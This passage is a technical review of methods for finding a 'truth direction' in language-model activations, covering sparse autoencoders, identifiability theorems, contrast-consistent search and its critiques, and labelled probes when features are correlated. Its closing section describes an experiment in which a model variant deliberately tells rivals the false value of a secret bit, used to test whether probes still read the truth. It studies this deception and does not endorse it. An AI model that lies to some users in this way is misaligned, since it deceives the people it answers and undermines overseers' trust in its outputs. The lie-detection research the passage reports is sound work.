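Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the unstable atoms reflect low-dimensional structure that reappears from run to run, although each run divides it into atoms differently. In artificial data with known features, the autoencoders could recover the subspace of a group of features without recovering the individual features. This is the rotation problem confined to small subspaces. If truth and its correlates share such a subspace, different runs could return different mixtures of them.

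Even a perfectly stable atom may represent the wrong thing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies features that researchers had taken to represent reasoning. In its mathematical model, a reasoning text adds two parts to the activation. One is a simple cue, such as the word "wait", which lies along a single direction. The other spreads over many directions because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. The sparse code is the set of atom strengths that minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute strengths. When the atoms are orthogonal, this shrinks every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength smaller than λ/2 to zero.

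Suppose the cue has strength 1, the spread-out part has a typical total length of 1, and λ = 0.2. The cue keeps 0.9 of its strength. If the spread-out part covers 900 directions, its typical strength along each is about 0.03, which is below the threshold of 0.1. By Ma and colleagues' bound, at most 0.3% of its squared length remains on average. The penalty therefore removes almost all of the intended concept and keeps most of its correlate, even though the atoms can represent both.

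Experiments by Ma and colleagues fit this account. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text. Inserting a few associated words into text without reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of these features. The remaining features failed other tests, in which a language model wrote counterexamples or paraphrased the reasoning.

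Whether the argument applies to truth depends on how the model encodes truth. If the model encodes truth differently in geography, arithmetic and biology, but encodes a correlate such as sentiment along one direction in all three, an autoencoder will tend to keep the correlate. But if truth has a single strong direction, as the idea of a truth direction implies, the penalty will preserve it too.

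### What predicting the next token determines

Another approach makes no assumption about sparsity and asks what a model's predictions imply about its activations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give a short proof of the result, mentioned earlier, that an invertible linear map connects the final activations of models with identical predictions. Write f(x) for the final activation after context x and g(y) for the vector of token y, so that the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). If a second model, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same length, gives the same probabilities, the ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens is also the same in both models. Taking logarithms gives

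(g′(y₁) − g′(y₀)) · f′(x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₀)) · f(x).

If f(x) has 4,096 coordinates, a researcher needs 4,096 such equations in which the token differences are linearly independent in both models. Stacking them gives L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the token differences. Both matrices are invertible, so f′(x) = Af(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every context x.

This rules out every nonlinear difference between the two models, but A is as unconstrained as the matrix M that rotates factors. Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider a result safe from this kind of freedom if it is the same for all equivalent solutions. The best accuracy that any linear probe could reach is therefore safe, but the choice of which vector in the model to call "truth" can change from one solution to another.

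Marconato and colleagues study which linear properties are shared by all models with the same next-token probabilities. One example is having a linear probe that takes the activation for a statement and gives the probability that the model would answer "yes" rather than "no" if then asked "Is this true?". They prove that, under suitable conditions, either all of these models have such a probe or none do. If the activations span the whole space, only one weight vector can reproduce these probabilities for every statement, so the probe's direction is unique within each model. However, it is a reading direction for the model's answer, which may depend on what the user believes or on which reply is more probable as text. A question about what most people believe would have its own unique direction.

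Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect activations to concepts more directly. They assume that yes/no or many-valued concepts generate text, and they allow these concepts to influence one another in any way. Under their conditions, the final activation is approximately

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b

where the vector in brackets has one entry for every combination c of concept values. Four yes/no concepts would give it 16 entries. The conditions include the diversity of tokens that Roeder and colleagues require. The text must also almost completely reveal the concepts behind it, and the probabilities of the concepts must change little from one token to another.

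Correlation between truth and agreement does not violate these assumptions, but the text may not reveal whether an obscure claim is true. Even if it does, A mixes the entries in an unknown way, and Liu and colleagues leave unmixing them to future work. They recovered directions for 27 concepts from pairs of texts that differed in only one concept, but they stress that such pairs are hard to construct even for human annotators. They also used these pairs to test four types of sparse autoencoder. For each concept they took the best-matching feature, and the average correlation with the concept's probability stayed below 0.8 for all four types. So the theorem explains why linear probes can work, but finding a particular concept still requires matched pairs.

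### Datasets conditioned on a concept

When the encoding may be nonlinear, a single unstructured dataset is not enough to identify the encoding, even if the factors are independent and non-normal. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that researchers need further information, such as the order of observations in time or a variable that changes the distribution of the factors. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) gets this information from several datasets, each filtered according to one or more concepts.

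They treat a concept as a score a · z, where z is an unobserved representation of the text and a is a fixed vector. A researcher starts with a base dataset, in which the concepts may be correlated in any way. A filtered dataset favours texts whose score is close to a chosen value v, so that a text with representation z appears with a frequency proportional to

p(z) · exp(−(v − a · z)² / 2σ²)

where p(z) is its frequency in the base dataset and σ measures how loose the filter is.

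Filtering on truth usually changes the average level of agreement too, because the two are correlated. This isn't a problem, because the filter changes the frequency of any two statements with the same truth score by the same factor, even if their levels of agreement differ. Comparing the filtered dataset with the base dataset therefore isolates the differences between statements that depend on truth alone.

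Rajendran and colleagues prove that a base dataset and n + 1 filtered datasets are typically enough to identify n concepts. Identifying truth, text probability, agreement and sentiment would therefore take six datasets. For example, a researcher could use one base dataset, four that each filter on a single concept, and one that filters on all four at different values. For every pair of concepts, some dataset must filter on the first without filtering on the second. The six datasets determine each concept's score up to scale and a constant, which gives a reading direction wherever the score is linear in the activation. An older proof technique would require nine datasets. Most results in the related field of causal representation learning need about as many datasets as the underlying representation has dimensions, which could be thousands.

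The number is this high partly because the theorem allows an unknown nonlinear encoding and does not require the researcher to know which dataset goes with which concept. With a linear encoding and a dataset known to be filtered on truth alone, one comparison with the base dataset would be enough in principle.

It is hard to make a filter that depends on truth alone. A researcher who collects "true" statements from settled facts is also filtering on wide acceptance, and the theorem would then identify whatever combination the filter used. The proof also assumes that concepts have continuous values, whereas a factual statement is normally either true or false. In artificial data that met the assumptions, with four concepts in an eight-dimensional representation, the recovered scores had an average correlation of 0.87 with the real ones.

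In their own experiment on truthfulness, Rajendran and colleagues used pairs of true and false answers to the same questions instead of six datasets. They argued that averaging the differences between the paired answers' activations would cancel everything except truth. This holds only if the other differences average out to zero. If the false answers are popular misconceptions, they may be systematically more probable or more widely believed, and averaging will preserve that difference. Adding weighted averages of the differences to the activations of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 25.7% to 29.5%, but a direction that mixed truth with one of its correlates might have done the same.

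| Assumption | What it guarantees | Likely violation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, at most one of them normal (ICA) | Encoding directions, up to order, sign and scale | All four candidate features are correlated |
| Independent factors with kurtosis above 3 (varimax) | The factors, up to order and sign | Correlation; balanced true/false labels have a kurtosis of 1 |
| Sparse codes with nearly orthogonal atoms that do not always occur together (sparse autoencoders) | Nearly the same atoms and codes in every training run | Truth and text probability are always present; correlated features may share a subspace |
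| Identical next-token probabilities and sufficiently diverse tokens | Final activations, up to an invertible linear map | Real models match only approximately; even if they matched exactly, the map could mix truth with its correlates |
| Discrete concepts that the text almost completely reveals | Log-probabilities of concept combinations, up to an unknown linear mixture | Text often does not reveal whether a claim is true |
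| A base dataset and n + 1 datasets filtered on n concepts | Each concept's score, up to scale and a constant | Filters for truth also select for wide acceptance; truth is not continuous |

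## Using logical consistency to find truth without labels

Independence, sparsity and the other assumptions above could hold for any feature, but logic provides an assumption about truth in particular. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and a researcher can check whether a probe follows this rule without knowing which of the two is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this idea to develop contrast-consistent search (CCS). They wanted to avoid labels because people cannot judge every claim a capable model might make.

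### How contrast-consistent search works

The researcher collects yes/no questions and writes each one with both answers. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each contrast pair is true and the other is false, but the method never uses labels for which is which. The model reads both texts, and the researcher stores the activation at the last token of each, x⁺ for "Yes" and x⁻ for "No".

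One obvious difference between the two activations is the final word itself. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every x⁺ and the average "No" activation from every x⁻. This step is called normalization. A linear probe then turns each activation into a number p(x) between 0 and 1, using the same formula as logistic regression. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the pairs:

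[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by always assigning 0.5 to both texts, so the confidence term, on the right, penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. A probe that assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Assigning 0.5 to both gives a loss of 0.25, and assigning 0.9 to both gives a loss of 1.45.

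To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The loss doesn't determine whether a high average means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test labels. They also describe a way to make this choice without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite classes, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" should produce a false statement. Whichever class the probe assigns to the joined statement is then the false one.

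Across five models and ten datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%. Choosing the answer to which the model gave the higher probability, after balancing the predictions between the two answers, had an accuracy of 67.2%. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from the model imitating falsehoods. This weakens the result as evidence that CCS found knowledge that the model's answers did not reflect.

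The argument for calling the result a truth direction assumes that few other features in a language model flip under negation. Topic, length and language stay the same when "Yes" becomes "No", so a probe that tracked them would have a high loss. If truth were one of only a handful of features that flip, finding a direction with a low loss would narrow the candidates to that handful.

### Any labelling satisfies the loss

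Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss does not favour truth over any other way of sorting the questions. Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now consider a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its consistency term is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

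and its confidence term is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's answer to each question is exactly h. With n questions there are 2ⁿ such rules, and they all do equally well.

A companion theorem applies to any probe and any rule for labelling the questions. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the rule's, the proof replaces both of the probe's probabilities, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), with 1 minus themselves. The consistency term becomes [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]², which equals its original value. The confidence term also stays the same if it treats values near 1 as confident too, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues make to the original loss. So for any probe and any labelling of the questions, some probe produces that labelling with the same loss.

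One of these rules is truth, which assigns 1 to questions whose correct answer is yes. The loss does not distinguish it from the rule about even numbers of letters.

The theorems allow the probe to be any function, but CCS uses a linear one, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express most of these rules. This restriction rules out few labellings of the training questions. Burns and colleagues trained on up to 600 questions per dataset, which gives up to 1,200 activations with a single prompt, and a linear probe in a 4,096-dimensional space can usually fit almost any labelling of that many points. A memorized labelling would not carry over to new questions, so a rule is a plausible alternative to truth only if the model encodes it. The theorems don't establish which rules the model encodes or which of those training finds, so both have to be tested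 empirically.

### Planted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS by adding rival features to the text. They used the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in half of the pairs and "Shed" in the rest. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Some probes did not find the added word, even though the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

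This result is puzzling at first, because "Banana" appears in both halves of a pair and so doesn't flip. In a discussion of a companion post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, readers worked out that the probe must be using a combination of two features. If banana is +1 and shed is −1, and "positive" is +1 and "negative" is −1, then the product of the two is +1 for a positive-banana text and −1 for its partner, with the signs reversed for shed. The product therefore flips in every pair. It also averages zero over all the texts that end in "positive", so normalization doesn't remove it. If a model encodes such products along their own directions, any feature that stays constant within a pair can produce a feature that flips, and it seems much less likely that only a few features flip.

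A more realistic experiment added a sentence saying that a character called Alice "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but barely predicted the sentiment of the review. With an instruction-tuned version of T5, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similar effect. They also point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, rather than representing her belief.

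In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but the prompt described her as disliking capitalism and always answering wrongly when a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given on company texts but remained accurate on other topics. Two simpler methods, which group the activation differences without any consistency term, still mostly gave the correct answer.

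The wording of a prompt can have a similar effect even when nobody deliberately adds a competing feature. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) repeated one of these tests with Mistral-7B on a set of true and false claims. CCS had an accuracy of 66% with a plain prompt, 73% with added instructions to read each claim literally, and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. A probe trained with labels scored 81% in all three cases, so the information was equally available each time, and the prompt had changed which direction was easiest for CCS to find.

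Not every attempt to make the probes track something other than truth succeeded. On Mistral-7B, Laurito and colleagues found that Alice's opinion lowered CCS's accuracy to 56%, but only a few probes tracked her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues also tried to show that CCS would pick up the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but the probes they got were inconsistent and inaccurate. The planted features show that CCS can find something other than truth, but it is less clear how often it does so on ordinary data.

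### Logic does little of the work

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2-7B with one term of the CCS loss at a time. On five datasets where ordinary CCS scored between 87% and 100%, average accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term. It fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation.

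The consistency term is weak because a probe can satisfy it without measuring anything. If the activations barely vary along the probe's direction, every probability is close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1. The confidence term rules out such directions by rewarding large scores, so it favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance.

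So CCS mostly finds whatever differs prominently between the two halves of a pair, which is often truth because the researcher built the pairs to differ in truth. Farquhar and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared CCS with a method that takes the direction of greatest variance in the differences x⁺ − x⁻. The two methods agreed more often than expected from their accuracies.

### Twenty probes at right angles

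Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested whether the direction is unique. He trained twenty CCS probes in sequence, requiring each to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, removing the first probe's direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%, and accuracy declined slightly over all twenty rounds.

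Roger also tested untrained probes with random weights. They averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, partly because the experimenter chooses the sign after seeing the labels, so accuracy can't fall below 50%. For those datasets, 75% is therefore a fairer baseline than 50%. CCS still clearly beat it. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate ones, so whatever CCS found was common to the datasets.

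Burns had suggested that a few bits of information, usually one to three, would be enough to pick out a model's beliefs from the candidates. Roger replied that at least 20 bits were necessary, because sums of the twenty probes were often good probes too, and including or leaving out each one gives 2²⁰ combinations, about a million.

But twenty directions can all read the same feature. Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate is then a reading direction that separates the classes perfectly, and the coordinates are all at right angles to each other, even though the model encodes only one feature, along (1, 1, …, 1). Roger also reports a result consistent with this. When he removed the difference between the average true and average false activations, which takes labels to compute, both CCS and supervised probes fell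 to about 50% accuracy.

Burns drew the same conclusion in a reply to Roger, and asked whether the twenty probes sort statements in roughly the same way. If they do, the choice of probe hardly matters for classifying those statements, but it would still matter to anyone who wanted to change the activation along "the" truth direction. Similar accuracy on ordinary questions also can't show that the probes would give the same answers on questions where truth and its correlates differ.

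### Choosing among the candidates

Defenders of the approach can accept that checking consistency under negation leaves several candidates. Burns expected a language model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently, since it is rarely useful to keep track of what a specific person, such as Bill Gates, would say. A researcher could find all of these features with a search much like Roger's, then choose among them with further tests.

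Burns proposed distinguishing what a model represents as true from what it predicts a human would say by using questions that the model can answer and no human can. On these questions, a feature that tracks human opinion should give a probability near 0.5, because people don't know the answer, while one that tracks what the model represents as true should give a probability near 0 or 1. The test requires no labels, only questions known to be too hard for people. It could not have been run on the models of 2022, which Burns guessed had only the feature that tracks human opinion.

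 The test also assumes that ignorance looks like a probability of 0.5, whereas people often hold confident opinions on matters they know nothing about.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few candidates. A model can predict internet text better if it represents superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. All of these flip under negation, and they would probably satisfy stricter consistency rules too. In the companion post, Farquhar and colleagues add that an advanced model could also simulate other advanced systems, whose views would be just as confident on questions too hard for people. Burns's test would not exclude those views. They list evidence that would change their minds, including a demonstration that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it simulates. Until someone provides such evidence, both sides are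 guessing at the number of candidates.

### What later variants repair

Cluster normalization, the method of Laurito and colleagues, deals with planted features. It averages the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever flips between them and keeps what they share, such as "Banana". It then groups the pairs into clusters by these averages and normalizes each cluster separately. Within the banana cluster, the product of planted word and answer is the same as the answer itself, so subtracting the cluster's "positive" and "negative" averages removes the product.

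On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% with random words, and from 56% to 77% with Alice's opinion. It barely changed the effect of the Professor Smith prompt, and Laurito and colleagues say the method does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge the model simulates.

Alice's opinions were random, which is the easiest case for cluster normalization. The method can't separate truth from a feature that always matches it. If Alice were always right, every "positive" text in the cluster where she says "positive" would be true, so subtracting the cluster's average would remove truth along with agreement.

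Schouten and Bloem replace the search with a calculation that has no random starting point. For a direction v of length 1, they compute

−2 Σ (v · x⁺)(v · x⁻)

summed over all pairs. The result is large when the two halves of a pair have large scores of opposite sign. The directions that maximize it, each at right angles to the ones before, are the eigenvectors of a matrix, and the value for each is its eigenvalue. One eigenvalue far above the rest suggests that the pairs differ in a single feature. Several large ones are a warning.

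The warning was useful on COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, where CCS typically did little better than guessing. Two eigenvalues stood out. The top direction tracked sentiment, because the two answers often differed in how pleasant they were, as with "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best of 30 CCS runs. The calculation separated the two directions, but Schouten and Bloem had to read the examples and check the labels to find out what each one represented.

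The method also separates truth and sentiment by convention, because its eigenvectors are always at right angles. If the model encodes the two along directions that are not at right angles, the method gets at least one of them wrong. If two eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of their eigenvectors fit equally well.

Schouten and Bloem then used four statements about each city, an affirmative and a negated statement with the right country and the same pair with the wrong country. The top three directions tracked whether the statement was true, whether it named the right country (negated or not), and whether it was negated. Deliberately varying negation thus separates truth from the presence of a negation.

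In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) also check consistency across four texts: a harmful claim and a safe claim, each followed by "Yes" in one text and "No" in another. They train the probe with the ordinary CCS loss and then measure, among other things, how far it accepts both claims or rejects both. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed their two measures by about 0.3 in the larger models, while formulating the pairs differently changed them by less than 0.1. This is evidence that the probes responded to the negation and not just to the form of the sentence. But the measures are only used to diagnose a probe after training, and a probe that tracked social acceptability would do as well on them as one that tracked truth.

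*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) tests alternative losses on the same contrast pairs. A better loss may more reliably find a feature whose value flips between the two statements in a pair, but it adds no information for distinguishing truth from other features that flip.

### Restrictions supplied and restrictions needed

Identifying the truth direction among the four candidate features requires three restrictions, one to rule out each of the other features. The table shows to what extent contrast pairs provide them.

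| Feature to keep out | What happens to it within a contrast pair | Does the method exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | "Yes" and "No" differ by about the same amount in every pair; longer answers can differ in either direction | Largely, for plain yes/no answers; not on COPA |
| Text probability | If one answer is likely, the other is unlikely | No |
| Agreement | If one answer matches an opinion, the other contradicts it | No, unless the opinion forms visible clusters and is not a perfect guide to truth |

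Text probability is especially hard to distinguish from truth using consistency alone. When "Yes" and "No" are the only likely answers, the probabilities that the model assigns to them add up to nearly 1, as the consistency term requires. Burns and colleagues have some evidence that CCS does more than read off these probabilities. When they put the answer in the middle of a text, where the model's output at the end should reveal little about it, CCS was still 93.7% accurate, compared with 71.6% for the output. But the task was to judge whether a product review was positive, so a feature for "the label matches the review" would have done equally well.

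Contrast pairs therefore supply about one of the three restrictions. CCS still returns a direction because it chooses among the remaining candidates by favoring high variance, which has no connection with truth. A researcher can supply part of the restriction on agreement without labels by assigning a stated opinion at random, as in the Alice experiment, but this does not cover agreement with people in general. To separate truth from popular belief or text probability, the researcher needs questions whose popular or probable answer is false, and finding them requires knowing the correct answers.

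## What a labelled probe measures when features are correlated

Researchers who know which statements are true can train a probe on the labels instead of searching for consistency, and most work on truth directions does this. The labels give the value of one factor, truth, for every training statement, but they do not determine the direction in which the model encodes it.

In the factor model, a rotation M changes the loadings from Λ to ΛM and the factors from f to M⁻¹f. Suppose truth is the first of four factors and the labels give its values. M must leave those values unchanged, which forces its first row to be (1, 0, 0, 0). The rest of its first column stays free, so the truth column of the loadings can still become

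λ_truth + m₂ λ_probability + m₃ λ_agreement + m₄ λ_sentiment

for any numbers m₂, m₃ and m₄. This is why two people can agree about the truth of every statement and still draw truth axes 31 degrees apart. Labelling agreement as well forces m₃ to be zero, and labels for text probability and sentiment do the same for m₂ and m₄. Truth's encoding direction needs those three extra sets of labels or something equivalent, and probe researchers usually have only the labels for truth.

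### Encoding and reading directions

A probe trained on truth labels alone still returns a definite direction, but its meaning depends on the fitting method. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using an example of two sensors recording a brain. One sensor picks up a signal of interest s plus a strong heartbeat d, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second sensor's reading from the first recovers s exactly, so the ideal weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in size, although the second sensor doesn't pick up s at all. Someone who assumed that large weights show where the brain produces s would therefore look in the wrong place, and Haufe and colleagues warn that this mistake could lead a surgeon to cut there.

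The weights (1, −1) are a filter, and the vector (1, 0), which describes how s appears in the sensors, is a pattern. In a language model, the pattern corresponds to the encoding direction and the filter to the reading direction. A reading direction has to pick up its target and also cancel everything else that moves the activation, and we can't tell from a single weight which of these it is for.

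In another of their examples, two classes differ by 3 units in one channel and not at all in a second. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and the second helps cancel noise in the first. Using both channels raises the correlation between the classifier's score and the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues also prove that every linear reading direction has exactly one matching encoding direction. For a single probe with weights w and score s, it is

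a = Σₓw / var(s)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the score, divided by the score's variance. The proof doesn't guarantee that the score measures the right thing. If a score mixes truth with agreement, a describes how the activations encode the mixture.

### Three common probes

The difference-of-means probe uses the direction

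d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the true and the false statements. Linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to Ronald Fisher in 1936, corrects d for the way activations vary within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting the class average from each one. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shifts weight away from directions in which statements of the same class vary a lot. The result is a reading direction, and the conversion formula turns it back into d, up to scale.

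Marks and Tegmark use the corrected version when the test statements come from the training dataset and plain d when they come from elsewhere. This makes sense because Σ describes only the dataset used to compute it.

Logistic regression has no such formula, but it can be related to the others in two special cases. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data gives the same direction as the linear discriminant, as Marks and Tegmark prove. If some direction separates the training classes perfectly, which is usual with 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred statements, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the direction with the widest gap between the classes.

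Most software adds a penalty on large weights. As the penalty grows, the weights shrink towards zero and their direction approaches d. The penalty's strength, which many people leave at its default, can therefore move a probe most of the way from a reading direction to an encoding direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regression to activations from Gemma-2-9B without a penalty and at three penalty strengths. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. Of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalized probe, about 23 were also in the top 30 with the weakest penalty, but only about 4 were with the strongest.

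In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested whether the difference of means or the weights of a standard linear classifier lay closer to a feature's actual encoding direction. They used image classifiers, where a researcher can add a feature and change nothing else. They put timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and altered single parts of computer-generated birds, then found the actual direction by comparing each image with and without the change. In every layer they tested, the difference of means was closer to this direction, although the classifier separated the two groups of images better. The same test for truth would need pairs of sentences that differ only in truth, which are hard to make.

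The difference of means has no protection against a feature that is correlated with the label. If every feature is 1 or −1 equally often, and their effects on the activation add up, then

d/2 = v_truth + r₁ v_probability + r₂ v_agreement + r₃ v_sentiment

where each v is an encoding direction and each r is that feature's correlation with truth. Economists call the extra terms omitted-variable bias. They have the same form as the terms that truth labels left free, with m₂, m₃ and m₄ now equal to the correlations in whichever dataset the researcher happened to use.

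### Truth and agreement at a correlation of 0.6

In the two-coordinate example, truth moves the activation along (1, 0) and agreement moves it along (0, 1). Truth and agreement are each 1 or −1 equally often, and they match on 80% of statements. Each coordinate now has independent noise with variance σ². True statements have an average agreement of 0.6 and false statements −0.6, so the class means are μ⁺ = (1, 0.6) and μ⁻ = (−1, −0.6). The difference of means points along (1, 0.6).

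For the linear discriminant we need the variation within each class. Truth is constant there, so the first coordinate varies only through noise, with variance σ². Agreement still varies, with variance 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, which gives the second coordinate a variance of 0.64 + σ². The coordinates are uncorrelated within a class, so we can divide each entry of (1, 0.6) by its own variance. After rescaling, the result is

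w ∝ (1, 0.6σ² / (0.64 + σ²)).

Truth's encoding direction is (1, 0) whatever the noise variance is here, but the direction of a probe fitted for accuracy is about (1, 0.04) when the variance is 0.04 and about (1, 0.37) when it is 1. With little noise, the first coordinate is a nearly perfect record of truth, so agreement adds almost no information. With a lot of noise, knowing that a statement agrees with someone helps predict whether it is true, so the probe gives agreement more weight.

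The conversion formula does not remove the agreement. With a noise variance of 1, the covariance matrix of the activations has 2 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere. Multiplying it by (1, 0.37) gives about (2.22, 1.33), which again points along (1, 0.6). Haufe and colleagues say that neither kind of model can disentangle correlated components.

If agreement instead moves the activation three times as far, along (0, 3), the difference of means becomes (1, 1.8). Ignoring noise, a true statement that disagrees has activation (1, −3) and scores 1 × 1 + 1.8 × (−3) = −4.4, while a false statement that agrees scores 4.4. Among statements where truth and agreement are opposed, the probe therefore ranks every false statement above every true one. It still has an AUROC of 0.96 on the original mix of statements, because it misranks a true–false pair only when truth and agreement are opposed in both statements,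 which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of pairs.

This can also happen when agreement is less than three times as strong. If its strength is k, an opposed true statement scores 1 − 0.6k², which is negative once k exceeds 1.29.

The table gives each probe's direction and its AUROC on the statements where truth and agreement are opposed.

| Strength of agreement | Noise variance | Difference of means | AUROC where opposed | Linear discriminant | AUROC where opposed |
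|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | (1, 0.6) | 0.99 | (1, 0.04) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0.6) | 0.69 | (1, 0.37) | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.04 | (1, 1.8) | 0.00 | (1, 0.01) | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | (1, 1.8) | 0.00 | (1, 0.27) | 0.61 |

A probe along (1, 0) would score 0.92 in the two noisy cases. The linear discriminant is less affected by strong agreement because strong agreement varies a lot within each class, so the correction shrinks the weight on agreement. The discriminant also reverses eventually, and at strength 3 it does so when the noise variance passes about 1.3.

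In every row, the linear discriminant is closer to truth's encoding direction than the difference of means is, the opposite of what Pahde and colleagues found in images. Neither ranking holds in general. In the earlier example, where two features were independent but encoded 45 degrees apart, the difference of means matched truth's encoding direction exactly and logistic regression was 45 degrees off. Real activations probably have both correlated features and overlapping directions, so neither probe is a safe default.

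### When the correlation reaches 1

If truth and agreement match on every training statement, agreement doesn't vary within a class, so the linear discriminant has no within-class variation to correct for. All three methods then return (1, k), where k is the strength of agreement relative to truth. Testing the probe on more statements of the same kind would not reveal that it mixes the two features. When truth and agreement are opposed, a true statement would score 1 − k², so the probe would rank true statements above false ones only if truth moves the activation further than agreement does.

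Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, measured a case of correlated features. Each prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model's task is to tell an ally the bit and a rival its opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes from prompt to prompt, so the letter alone does not reveal which bit it stands for. On ally prompts the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, so a probe trained on those prompts to predict the bit is the same as one trained to predict the prescribed answer.

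On rival prompts the two labels are always opposite. Any probe trained on ally prompts must then satisfy

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

when a researcher measures both on rival prompts. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one, so the equation holds for any scores whatsoever. Jayabahu confirmed it to within rounding error in 751 combinations of setup and layer, which is a check on the code and reveals nothing about the models.

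The main result comes from a version of Gemma-2-9B that answered every rival falsely. At the final layer, probes trained on ally prompts had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival prompts, across three separately trained copies of the model. Probes trained on ally and rival prompts together scored 1.000 at the same layer. The activations therefore still contained the information about truth, and the low score doesn't mean that the model had hidden it or stopped representing it.

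The mixed probes had 700 training examples and the ally-only probes about 350. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers, so the extra examples could account for part of the improvement. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain an AUROC near 0, though, since a badly trained probe should drift towards 0.5.

Aliasing doesn't determine which of the correlated features a probe will track. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the ally-only probes for those models had AUROCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival prompts. In four of the models that Jayabahu compared, the cosine similarity between the mixed and ally-only probe directions was between 0.53 and 0.59, so a mixed probe isn't simply an ally-only probe with its sign reversed.

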